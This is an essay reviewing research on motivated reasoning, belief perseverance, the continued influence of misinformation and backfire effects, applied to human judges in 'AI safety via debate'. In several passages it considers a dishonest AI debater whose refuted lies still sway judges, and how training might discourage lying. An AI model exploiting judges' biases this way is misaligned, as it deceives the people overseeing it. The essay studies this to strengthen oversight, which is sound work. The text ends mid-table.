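*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applies this objection to political research. Researchers typically decide at random whether a participant sees evidence that favours or embarrasses the participant's party, but they don't randomise party loyalty or prior beliefs. Evidence that embarrasses a party usually also conflicts with what its supporters already believe about the world. If supporters rate that evidence as weak, the cause could be party loyalty or those prior beliefs.

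In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) argue that the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change is weaker than many researchers suppose, because an observer cannot easily tell whether someone distrusts climate scientists or wants them to be wrong. People who sincerely want the right answer may still disagree about which sources are credible.

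Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tried to distinguish whether people reason from their prior beliefs or to protect their political party. They asked people for their prior beliefs, then had them assess arguments about climate change, with some people under time pressure or doing a distracting task. People who could think freely brought their judgments more closely into line with their prior beliefs. But once the researchers took prior beliefs into account, more thinking did not increase the influence of political party. This is what one would expect if people were reasoning from their prior beliefs, and it does not support the idea that they reason to protect their party.

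Two people who move in opposite directions after reading the same evidence may both be reasoning fairly. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can happen when they disagree about some other fact that affects what the evidence means. Suppose two judges each give a 20% chance that a remedy is useless, then learn that a published trial found no benefit. One trusts medical research and thinks such a trial is ten times as likely if the remedy is useless, so this judge's estimate rises to 71%. The other believes that drug companies pay for unfavourable trials of remedies that threaten their sales and ignore remedies that do not work. This judge thinks the trial is three times as likely if the remedy works, so the estimate falls to 8%. An observer might call this a backfire effect, although both judges have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

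People can also give evidence too little weight without favouring either side. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* compared psychologists with a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner. After reading whether well-known findings had held up in new experiments, the psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, whether the evidence should have raised or lowered their confidence. This caution is much less harmful in a debate than resistance. In the earlier example of a long debate, the fair judge came to favour the honest side after four rounds, a judge who applied the exponent of 0.5 to both sides' arguments would have done so after seven, and the resistant judge never did.

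### What defenders of motivated reasoning reply

In 1990, Kunda accepted that this objection applied to many of the studies she reviewed. She answered it partly with an experiment of her own, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. A personal stake explains this pattern better than prior belief does, though this holds only if men and women began with similar beliefs.

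Taber and Lodge see merit in both interpretations. They accept that people may reasonably give weight to attitudes they have thought about carefully, especially when new information comes from political opponents. But they say fair updating requires people to assess new evidence independently of what they already believe. Someone who bends every piece of evidence to fit a belief can never learn that the belief is wrong. This requirement needs careful wording. As the example of the two judges and the study shows, a fair judge may let a prior belief affect their opinion of the study's quality, provided the belief doesn't also reduce the factor by which the odds change.

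The tables of numbers provide a more direct reply. Participants have to say only what the data show, and the correct answer is the same whether or not gun bans reduce crime. Stagnaro and colleagues also found that political alignment still affected accuracy after adjusting for people's prior beliefs. This is probably the strongest evidence for a motive among the numeracy studies, but it is not conclusive. People may recheck a calculation when the answer surprises them and stop when it is what they expected, even if they don't care about the issue. The adjustment also removes the influence of prior beliefs only as far as the survey questions capture them.

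A prior belief may itself be the product of earlier motivated reasoning. The judge who distrusts drug companies may have adopted that view years ago because it helped preserve a belief in the remedy. Experimenters who recorded the distrust as a prior belief, and found that the judge reasoned fairly from it, would miss the motive.

### Assigning the motive at random

To separate the effect of a motive from that of a prior belief, an experimenter has to assign the motive at random. Kunda describes an experiment in which people estimated the probability that a particular car was green. They knew what share of cars were green, but people usually ignore such information. People asked to answer as the lawyer for the green car company did use it, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. They learned nothing new about the car from the role, so only the motive can explain the change.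 Kunda notes that the experiment does not show whether they would have used the information if it had hurt their client.

The saliva test comes close to this design, because subjects did not choose what the strip would mean. However, most of them presumably felt healthy, so bad news would have been surprising as well as unwelcome. A version in which both results were equally likely would remove this ambiguity.

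The same approach would work with a debate. The experimenters would choose a question on which judges have no opinion. For each judge, they would toss a coin to pick one of the two answers, and promise to donate to a charity the judge cares about if that answer turns out to be true. Judges could not earn the donation by voting a certain way, and they would be paid separately for accuracy. All the judges would read the same debate. Because the coin toss makes the two groups of judges alike on average, any systematic difference in their final probabilities would come from the promised donation.

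The experimenters could tell some judges about the donation only after the debate. Comparing them with the other judges would show whether the stake affects how people read arguments or only what they report. Varying the strength of the honest argument would also let the experimenters estimate the exponent in the odds model. To measure the effect of a contrary prior belief by itself, they could give a separate group with no stake background information that makes the true answer seem unlikely.

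In *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), a talk at the conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), the speakers announced that they would replicate the study by Bago and colleagues and extend it by manipulating people's motivation directly.

A randomly assigned stake is bound to be weak, because experimenters cannot assign a judge a religion, a profession or decades-old friendships with people who all vote the same way. If a small donation biased judges, that would be good evidence that motives matter in debate. But judges with much more to lose might resist the better rebuttal even if the donation had no effect.

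## What survives of a belief after it is refuted

A judge with no stake in the answer can still be slow to give up a false belief. In experiments going back to the 1970s, people kept believing a claim even after they accepted that researchers had invented the evidence for it. This persistence can occur without a motive, so choosing impartial judges would not get rid of it. A debater might therefore benefit from a false argument even after the opponent has refuted it.

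### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In two experiments reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all women, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of how sensitive they were to others. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each woman she had done well or badly, then revealed that the result had nothing to do with her answers. The women accepted this, but the invented result still strongly influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do next time.

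In the second experiment, observers who watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, also kept their false impressions. The observers had no reason to hold on to a false success, as someone who wanted to think well of themselves might. The women's mistaken beliefs about themselves generally disappeared when the researchers also explained how an impression can outlast its evidence.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether a belief about the world also survives after its evidence is discredited. Seventy Stanford students took part in their first experiment. Most of them read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and how each had responded to dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious choice. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of these readers and the cautious one for the other half. These readers then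 wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the evidence was invented, that other students had read the opposite, and that the researchers did not know the true relationship.

Finally, the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would make the risky choice in five new dilemmas. In a second experiment, with 60 students, only some wrote an explanation. The table gives the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points.

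| Treatment | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: explained, not told of the invention | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
| First experiment: explained, then told | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
| Second experiment: did not explain, not told | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Second experiment: explained, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Second experiment: did not explain, then told | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

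If the students had discarded the invented evidence completely, the gap would have closed. In the first experiment, about 71% of the gap remained. In the second, 45% remained among students who had not written an explanation and 84% among those who had. However, the second experiment had no group that wrote an explanation and never learned the truth, so writing may have strengthened the belief before the refutation instead of protecting it from the refutation.

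Anderson and colleagues checked whether the students had understood what they had been told. All seemed able to describe it accurately, and none suspected it was untrue. They felt it had little bearing on the real relationship, which by then seemed obvious to them. One student who had read about successful risk-takers warned the researchers that the study would fail, because nobody could be convinced of the opposite.

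The researchers argue that the belief survives because a causal story can remain plausible without the facts that prompted it. Someone who has reasoned that firefighters must take risks to save lives still finds the reasoning plausible after learning that the two firefighters were fictitious. In the first experiment, students who wrote down a general principle kept more of the belief than students who only restated the two cases, but the second experiment did not clearly confirm this.

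Anderson and colleagues accept that some persistence is reasonable, since an invented case can remind people of a real mechanism or of other evidence they had overlooked. But students were randomly assigned a version to read, and the two groups still ended up with opposing views. The students had little reason to prefer either conclusion, because the subject hardly concerned them and they answered anonymously.

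In a debate, the dishonest debater can give the judge a plausible, ready-made explanation of why a false answer would be true. The judge may still find that answer likely after the honest debater has refuted every fact offered in its support.

### Why a refutation should offer another explanation

Psychologists call it the continued influence effect when people keep relying on information they know has been retracted. The standard experiment comes from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), in which participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. When asked questions such as what might have caused the explosions, many still mentioned the paint and gas, even though they could recall the correction. *I know It's false, but I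 keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) is a replication study whose title describes this state of mind.

In later experiments of this kind, a retraction alone has typically cut references to the false information by only about half. Johnson and Seifert found that a correction worked better if it also gave readers evidence of another cause, such as arson. One explanation is that people understand events through a mental model of what caused what. Removing the paint and gas leaves the fire without a cause unless the correction supplies another, and people seem to prefer a complete account that contains an error to an incomplete one.

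The participants had no reason to want the closet to contain paint, so this effect doesn't need a motive either.

An honest debater should therefore say what is true as well as what is false. In the household remedy example, pointing out that satisfied customers prove nothing leaves the judge wondering why they felt better. The debater can explain that most colds clear up within a week or two. When nobody knows the right cause and the debater can show only that the proposed one is wrong, the judge is more likely to go back to the refuted answer.

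The order of presentation seems to matter less. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared correction formats in four experiments and found that format makes little difference as long as the correction contains the key ingredients.

### How far corrections lower belief

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, usually express the size of an effect as *d*. For corrections, *d* is the difference in average belief between people who did and did not receive the correction, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely beliefs vary. If beliefs follow a bell curve and a correction has *d* = 0.39, about 65% of uncorrected people believe the claim more strongly than the average corrected person does. At *d* = 1.14, about 87% do.

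Two earlier meta-analyses found substantial effects of correcting misinformation. One from 2017, on misinformation in general, put the effect between *d* = 1.14 and 1.33, and another from 2018 found a medium-sized effect of roughly *d* = 0.75. Corrections appeared much less effective for science. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 results from studies with 60,861 participants and concluded that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were, on average, unsuccessful. They estimated an effect of *d* = 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43, so the data were compatible with no effect.

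Chan and Albarracín also found that corrections worked better when they were detailed, when the audience was probably familiar with both sides, and when the issue was not politically polarized. Contested political questions are therefore likely to be hard for debate.

They later found mistakes in how they had coded some results. The corrected estimate is *d* = 0.11 (interval −0.04 to 0.26), based on 245 results from 75 studies. The main conclusions stayed the same.

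### The dispute over scientific misinformation

The dispute is about what this average measures. Some of the experiments compare belief after a correction with belief before it, when people had seen only the misinformation. Chan and Albarracín call the difference the correction effect. Others compare belief after the correction with belief before people had seen the misinformation, and this difference is the misinformation persistence effect. Experiments can also make either comparison between separate groups of people. Chan and Albarracín reversed the sign of the persistence effects, pooled them with the correction effects, and called the average the debunking effect.

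Suppose people rate a claim at 30 out of 100, then read misinformation that raises their rating to 70, and then read a correction that lowers it to 50. The correction effect is 20, the drop from 70 to 50. The persistence effect is also 20, the gap that remains between 50 and the original 30, but it is counted as negative. The average of the two is therefore zero, although the correction has undone half of the misinformation's effect. If the correction had lowered the rating only to 60, the average would be −10.

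Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, compares pooling correction and persistence effects to averaging a diet's success and failure. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five has five pounds of success and five of failure, but nobody would average the two and conclude that the diet did nothing. Simmons separated the two kinds of result in the corrected data and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39, both clearly different from zero. The pooled figure was slightly positive largely because the data contained more correction effects than persistence effects. He advises against citing even his separate averages, because the experiments differed too much for any average of them to mean much.

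Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They attribute the null result to pooling two different types of effect, and they worry about its influence. By their count, 18 of 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections of scientific misinformation do little or nothing.

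Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the pooling in a reply that appeared online in October 2025 and in the journal's December issue. They gave three reasons:

- In ordinary use, to debunk a claim is to show that it is false, which is more than lowering people's belief in it. On their measure, zero is a draw between the correction and the misinformation.
- Only 28% of the experiments allowed both comparisons, while 45% measured correction alone and 27% persistence alone. Pooling let them use all the results to study what makes corrections more or less successful, which was their stated aim.
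- Each set of results showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of some findings to go unpublished. Ineffective corrections seemed to be missing from one set and cases of weak persistence from the other. The pooled results looked more balanced.

They also reread the 52 papers and found only six that called corrections ineffective. They say that they never suggested this themselves, and they give the correction effect on its own as *d* = 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. (Simmons's figure is higher because he used a different statistical model.)

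The first reason is fair as a matter of definition, but the original wording encouraged the misreading. Giving Compass, a philanthropy website, quotes Chan on the 2023 result: "People believe in the misinformation as much before as after the debunk." The separate correction effect contradicts that statement. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín also describe a negative average as a sign of backfire, but in the example above the average was −10 even though the correction had lowered belief.

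The argument about publication bias is a weak defence of the pooled figure, because two sets of results distorted in opposite directions can look balanced together while each remains distorted. But the argument is a good reason to be cautious about the correction effect. If failed corrections tend to go unpublished, the true effect is smaller than 0.39.

Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the original analysis's main finding of no significant effect, but the effect became statistically significant when they used other methods of meta-analysis. The null result therefore depends partly on the method, as well as on what is pooled.

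The two sides largely agree on the facts. Both find that correcting scientific misinformation reduces belief in it but does not eliminate it. Two weeks after the exchange, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, were both listed as co-authors of a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025).

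Education research also suggests that refutation works for scientific topics. A refutation text states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct view. *The Effectiveness of Refutation Text in Confronting Scientific Misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) combined 294 results from 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished. Readers of refutation texts consistently did better than readers of texts without a refutation. None of the 26 features the researchers examined strengthened or weakened this advantage.

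The other readers in this comparison also had a text on the subject, so the result suggests that an honest debater gains more by directly confronting the judge's misconception than by only explaining the right answer well. But nobody was arguing for the misconception, as a dishonest debater would.

### How long corrections last

Corrections can wear off quickly. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) describes two large experiments that followed a total of 6,983 participants over time. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect was gone within two weeks. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the delay and found that simple reminders of the correction made its effect last considerably longer.

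The fading of a rebuttal's effect does little harm to a single training debate, because the judge gives a verdict right after the exchange, when the effect is strongest. It would matter more if a debate continued over several weeks or if judges later returned to related questions. An honest debater who convinced the judge in one session might find much of the old belief restored by the next, and have to win the same point again.

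An experiment that measures belief weeks after a correction will underestimate how much a judge's belief changes at the time of the verdict, while one that measures it immediately will overestimate how much the judge has learned.

### Partial correction and a yes-or-no verdict

A partial correction may help a public health campaign a great deal without helping an honest debater at all. A judge whose confidence in a falsehood drops from 90% to 60% still picks the wrong side, while one whose confidence drops from 55% to 45% switches to the right side despite moving much less.

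The table shows roughly how many judges in a group would vote for the falsehood after a refutation as effective as the average correction of scientific misinformation (*d* = 0.39), and after one that matches the lower estimate from 2017 (*d* = 1.14). These figures rest on three assumptions: the judges' beliefs follow a bell curve, a refutation shifts all of them by the same amount, and each judge votes for whichever answer seems more likely.

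| Judges who favour the falsehood at first | After a refutation with *d* = 0.39 | After a refutation with *d* = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 13% |
| 80% | 67% | 38% |
| 95% | 90% | 69% |

When judges start out evenly divided, even the weaker refutation wins most of the votes. When 80% of them share the misconception, the weaker refutation raises the honest side's share from 20% to 33%, but the honest side still lacks the advantage that training needs. When 95% share the misconception, even the stronger refutation fails to win most of the votes. Rewarding debaters based on the judges' probabilities instead of their votes would at least reflect the shift in the judges' beliefs.

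These figures describe corrections that people mostly read once, without a chance to reply. A debater can answer objections, and AI systems that respond to a person's own reasons have reduced false beliefs in conversation. But a debater's opponent can also dispute a correction immediately, which doesn't usually happen with a fact-check.

Persistence can also hurt the honest side when the judge starts with no opinion. Suppose the dishonest debater makes a false claim of strength 4 and the honest debater refutes it completely. For a fair judge, the claim's strength falls to 1 and the odds return to where they were. If the claim instead keeps a strength of 2, three such claims multiply to a strength of 8, and the judge gives the honest side an 11% chance of being right even though it refuted all three.

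In that case, lying benefits a debater even when the opponent exposes every lie, which would undermine the central claim of "AI safety via debate". This result depends on the judge treating each claim separately. Readers of the warehouse story had no particular reason to blame anyone for the error, but a judge who catches a debater in a lie may trust that debater less from then on. If the loss of trust outweighs the remaining influence of the refuted claims, training would still discourage lying.

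## Whether refutations backfire

Even a partial correction moves a judge towards the truth, but a refutation that backfires leaves the honest debater worse off than saying nothing. One study of American students, mentioned in more than 300 news articles, popularised the idea that refuting political falsehoods backfires.

### The weapons-of-mass-destruction experiment

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) describes an experiment from autumn 2005 with 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest. All of them read a mock Associated Press article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq War. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could suggest that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (WMD). For some students, chosen at random, the article then described the Duelfer Report, which found that Iraq had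 no WMD stockpiles and no active programme to produce WMD before the American invasion.

The students then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles, but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed the weapons just before American forces arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who read a correction agreed, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among the other 97 students, the correction worked in the intended direction, with 13% agreeing after reading it and 22% agreeing without it.

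Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people who argue against an unwelcome correction in their heads can think of so many points for their own side that they end up more convinced of their original belief. Nyhan and Reifler doubt that distrust of the media explains this result, because a reader who distrusts an article can ignore the correction, which would leave the belief unchanged.

The students answered only once, so the researchers could compare the two groups but could not observe whether anyone changed their mind. With 33 conservatives divided between the groups, one student's answer shifts a group's percentage by several points. The statement may also have contributed to the result, because a conservative who had just read that Iraq had no weapons could reconcile this with the case for war by agreeing that Saddam had hidden them.

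In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler tested three corrections on 197 students, with mixed results:

- **WMD again:** With a simpler article and a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. It failed among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them.
- **Tax cuts:** The correction disputed Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among 60 conservatives, 36% agreed with the claim without the correction and 67% with it. The figures for the other 136 students were 31% and 28%.
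- **Stem cells:** The correction explained that Bush had not banned stem cell research. It reduced the false belief among centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals, the group that Nyhan and Reifler expected to resist it.

The researchers also attributed the article to either the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the apparent source made no detectable difference. Two of the four corrections backfired, both among conservatives, and the best-known result did not recur a few months later.

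### Attempts to find the effect again

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and found none that triggered backfire. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had expected backfire among both liberals and conservatives, so they had picked the most controversial politicians and statements. One statement was Hillary Clinton's reference to an "epidemic of gun violence", which was followed by a correction that gun violence had fallen sharply over the previous two decades.

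Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections moved beliefs significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues, people showed no clear response, so at worst they resisted the corrections.

The one partial exception was over WMD. According to Poynter, an earlier version of the study, with 36 issues and 8,100 people, found backfire on that issue when the researchers asked a convoluted question, but not when they asked a simpler one. The wording of Nyhan and Reifler's statement may therefore partly explain the 2005 result. Wood and Porter still found that people accepted a correction more readily when it contradicted the other side's politicians, so their results do not rule out motivated reasoning.

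Other researchers have also failed to find backfire. Guess and Coppock found none in three survey experiments, two with online workers and one with a nationally representative sample, even under conditions that should, in theory, have made it likely. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) reports two experiments in which people still believed false claims less after an explanation than before it.

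Nyhan has since revised his view of the effect's importance. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he writes that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general the original finding was, and describes an emerging consensus that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He argues instead that false beliefs last because they are linked to group identities and because politicians and media keep reinforcing them. A judge who hears only the two debaters gets no such outside reinforcement during the debate, but may still associate the false answer with a group they belong to.

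### Worldview and familiarity

Psychologists have proposed two reasons why a refutation might backfire. In a worldview backfire effect, people defend a belief that matters to them, as Nyhan and Reifler thought the conservatives had done. In a familiarity backfire effect, the refutation repeats the false claim, and people later believe the claim because it sounds familiar. An honest debater who says "this remedy does not cure colds" still mentions the remedy and the cure together, which could make the false claim more familiar.

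Researchers could avoid worldview backfire by picking judges who have no stake in the question, but familiarity backfire would affect those judges too. It would also be hard to avoid, since a debater usually has to mention a claim to refute it.

In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the evidence for worldview and familiarity backfire effects. They concluded that worldview backfire is extremely unlikely in a broad group of people. Almost all reported cases come from subgroups defined by their politics or attitudes, and these subgroups differ from study to study. They include people worried about vaccine side effects, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin.

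The review finds even less support for familiarity backfire. The idea came from an unpublished study of a leaflet that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. People who read the leaflet viewed vaccination less favourably than people who had not seen it, but later researchers could not reproduce this result. Repeating a false claim without correcting it does make people believe it more, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This rarely happens, if ever, when a clear correction accompanies the claim. A meta-analysis of ten studies found that corrections worked about equally well whether or not they repeated the claim. Some experiments outside the meta-analysis found that repeating the claim just before the correction helped, possibly because people then notice the contradiction. The illusory truth effect also disappeared in one study when researchers asked people to rate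 the statements' accuracy, which is close to what a debate judge has to do.

Corrections might be more likely to backfire when people have never heard the false claim, because the correction itself makes it familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) found a weak backfire effect from such corrections in its first experiment, but the next two gave evidence against it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) repeated a study that had reported a backfire effect from comparing vaccine myths with facts. It used better measures and did not find the effect.

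The psychologists Autry and Duarte did report backfire when people read a correction without first reading the claim. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) suggests that their corrections may have seemed odd, since people do not normally deny something nobody has said, but it did not test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, an honest debater should avoid rebutting claims the opponent has not made.

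### How a noisy scale imitates backfire

Some apparent backfire comes from how researchers measure belief. People asked the same question twice often give different answers, even if nothing has changed their minds. Averaging the answers to several questions usually gives more consistent results than asking one, because errors on different questions partly cancel out. In the studies that Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed, backfire appeared on 37% of measures that used one question and 8% of those that used several.

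Suppose 180 people all believe in a household remedy with a strength of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale is noisy, so each answer is equally likely to be 2 points too low, right or 2 points too high. At first, a third answer 4, a third 6 and a third 8. Half of the people then read a refutation that lowers their true belief to 5. The other half read nothing, and their belief stays at 6. Everyone then answers again, with the same noise.

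The people who read the refutation now answer 3, 5 or 7. Two thirds of those who first answered 4 now give a higher number, as do a third of those who first answered 6. So 30 of the 90 people seem to believe in the remedy more strongly than before, although the refutation weakened everyone's belief.

The table shows the average change in each group.

| First answer | Change after the refutation | Change without it | Effect of the refutation |
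|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Everyone | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Among people who first answered 4, those who read the refutation rose by an average of 1 point, while those in the control group, who read nothing, rose by 2. The refutation therefore made the rise smaller. Both groups rose because everyone's first answer was too low by chance, and their second answers were not. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated. Without the control group, a researcher would have concluded that the refutation backfired.

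Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested this explanation in two experiments with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, including one that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is mainly made of meat. Only one of two groups then read a correction of each claim. Three weeks later, both groups rated the claims again. The researchers counted a rise of at least two points as an increase in belief, because a smaller rise might only mean that someone was undecided between two numbers.

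In the first experiment, belief in a claim rose for an average of 13% of the people who had read the correction and 24% of those who had not. In the second, the figures were 14% and 25%, though the article swaps them by mistake, as its statistical test shows. Belief did not rise significantly more often with a correction than without one on any of the 21 claims.

Without corrections, belief in the claims rose partly because everyone had seen them before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. The researchers therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the control group's first ratings, and the corrected group still believed the claims much less.

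Reliability also predicted which corrections would seem to backfire. The researchers measured it for each claim by how closely the control group's two ratings agreed. When a claim's ratings were less reliable, its correction seemed to backfire for more people, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. (A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the claims by reliability exactly reversed their ranking by backfire.) Corrections did not backfire more often for claims that participants considered important. They did not backfire more often for strongly believed claims either, although the worldview theory predicts that they would. In the second experiment, corrections of weakly believed claims backfired more, which is what regression to the mean would produce.

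These results compare claims, so they cannot rule out that a refutation backfired for some individuals. Even on a good scale, ratings may also be unreliable because people have no settled opinion.

Regression to the mean does not explain the 2005 result, because Nyhan and Reifler had a control group and measured belief only once. But a noisy question increases chance differences between small groups, and their main result came from one question and 33 conservatives. The same problems could affect debate experiments. If judges record their confidence before and after a debate, some will by chance seem to have moved away from the better argument. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of judges who record their confidence twice without hearing that argument.

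### Where backfire remains possible

Researchers have not ruled out backfire in small groups with unusual beliefs. The 2022 experiments, for example, used ordinary online participants and did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists. But no subgroup has shown the effect consistently, so researchers cannot yet say which judges to exclude.

A refutation might also be more likely to backfire in a debate than in a fact-check, because the dishonest debater gives judges counterarguments beyond the ones they think of themselves.

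A correction can also do harm without strengthening the belief it targets. *From emergence to amplification* (2026), a review of research on health misinformation, cites two reviews that found no risk of backfire, but it also describes a study by Hoes and colleagues that found fact-checks and similar measures can make people more suspicious of all information, true or false. In a debate, this would hurt the honest side if the suspicion fell mainly on the debater who kept correcting the other. If the judge became equally suspicious of both debaters, it would only slow the judge down.

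*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) reports effects that it calls backfire, but these came from videos that taught people to recognize manipulation, not from refutations. Some viewers became less confident that they could detect manipulation, or more willing to share certain manipulative posts. These effects were usually small.

Attitudes can also harden while factual beliefs improve. In a 2015 study of the flu vaccine, Nyhan and Reifler found that people accepted that the vaccine does not cause flu, but those most worried about side effects became less willing to have it. Another researcher used the same methods and questions two years later and found no backfire. Wood and Porter's corrections changed what people believed about the facts but not which policies they preferred. That difference matters little if the judge has to decide whether a remedy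 works, but if the question is what a government should do, the judge could accept all of the honest debater's factual points and still decide for the other side.

This evidence mainly supports responsiveness, one of the two requirements that training places on judges. If the exponent in the odds model is rarely negative, an honest debater seldom has a reason to withhold a refutation. The evidence has less bearing on the other requirement, honest advantage, because partial corrections may not change the verdict. Even the support for responsiveness is incomplete, because most of these experiments compared a correction with no correction. They show that a refutation usually works better than silence, but not that a strong refutation works better than a weak one.

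## Whether stronger arguments move resistant people more

Testing whether a strong refutation works better than a weak one requires giving similar people strong and weak arguments for the same unwelcome conclusion. Social psychologists have done this since the 1970s, mostly with American students. They have also varied how much the conclusion mattered to the listener, which they call involvement.

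### Good and bad arguments for an unwelcome exam

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was collecting ideas for policy changes. Each student heard a recording arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. The researchers said they wanted ratings of the recording's broadcast quality, and asked for the students' own opinions as if these were a side issue.

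They varied three things independently:

- **The stake:** The new policy would start either the following year or in ten years, when these students would be long gone.
- **The arguments:** The strong recording gave evidence, for example that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak one relied on opinions and anecdotes, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both contained eight arguments and were equally long.
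- **The source:** The proposal came either from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.

The table shows how much the students favoured the exam after hearing a recording, on a standardized scale where 0 is the average. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, scored −0.18.

| Start of the exam and source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
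|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year, high school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| In ten years, commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the arguments, and the source made little difference. For the other students, the source made about twice as much difference as the arguments. Only the two groups that might have to take the exam and heard strong arguments for it were clearly more favourable than the students who had heard nothing.

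Petty and colleagues explain this by effort. Someone who will be affected by a decision has a reason to get it right and works through the arguments, while someone who will not be affected relies on simple cues, such as who is speaking. Memory does not explain the result, because students who recalled more of the arguments were no more likely to agree with them.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. Argument quality mattered more to people who were involved with the product, while a celebrity endorser mattered more to people who were not. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that people who expected to discuss a topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and that the speaker's likability made no difference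 to them. But as Petty and colleagues point out, even someone who ignored the content of the arguments would notice that there were more of them. A debater could exploit such a listener with a long list of poor points.

These results give some reason to doubt that the best judge is one with no stake. The students with something to lose were the ones who noticed whether the arguments were good. A judge who does not care about the answer might instead go by which debater sounds more authoritative.

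### Interests and values

An exam next year threatens a student's plans, but few students define themselves by their opposition to exams. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, argued that psychologists had been using one word for different states of mind. They sorted 38 studies by what was at stake for the listener:

- **Outcome-relevant involvement** (20 studies): the issue affects something the person hopes to achieve soon, such as graduating.
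- **Value-relevant involvement** (15 studies): the person's opinion is tied to lasting values, as opinions about abortion often are.
- **Impression-relevant involvement** (5 studies): the person expects others to learn their opinion and judge them for it.

Two of the studies tested two kinds. For each kind, Johnson and Eagly compared how far highly involved and less involved people moved towards an unwelcome message. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the highly involved people moved further.

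| Type of involvement | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
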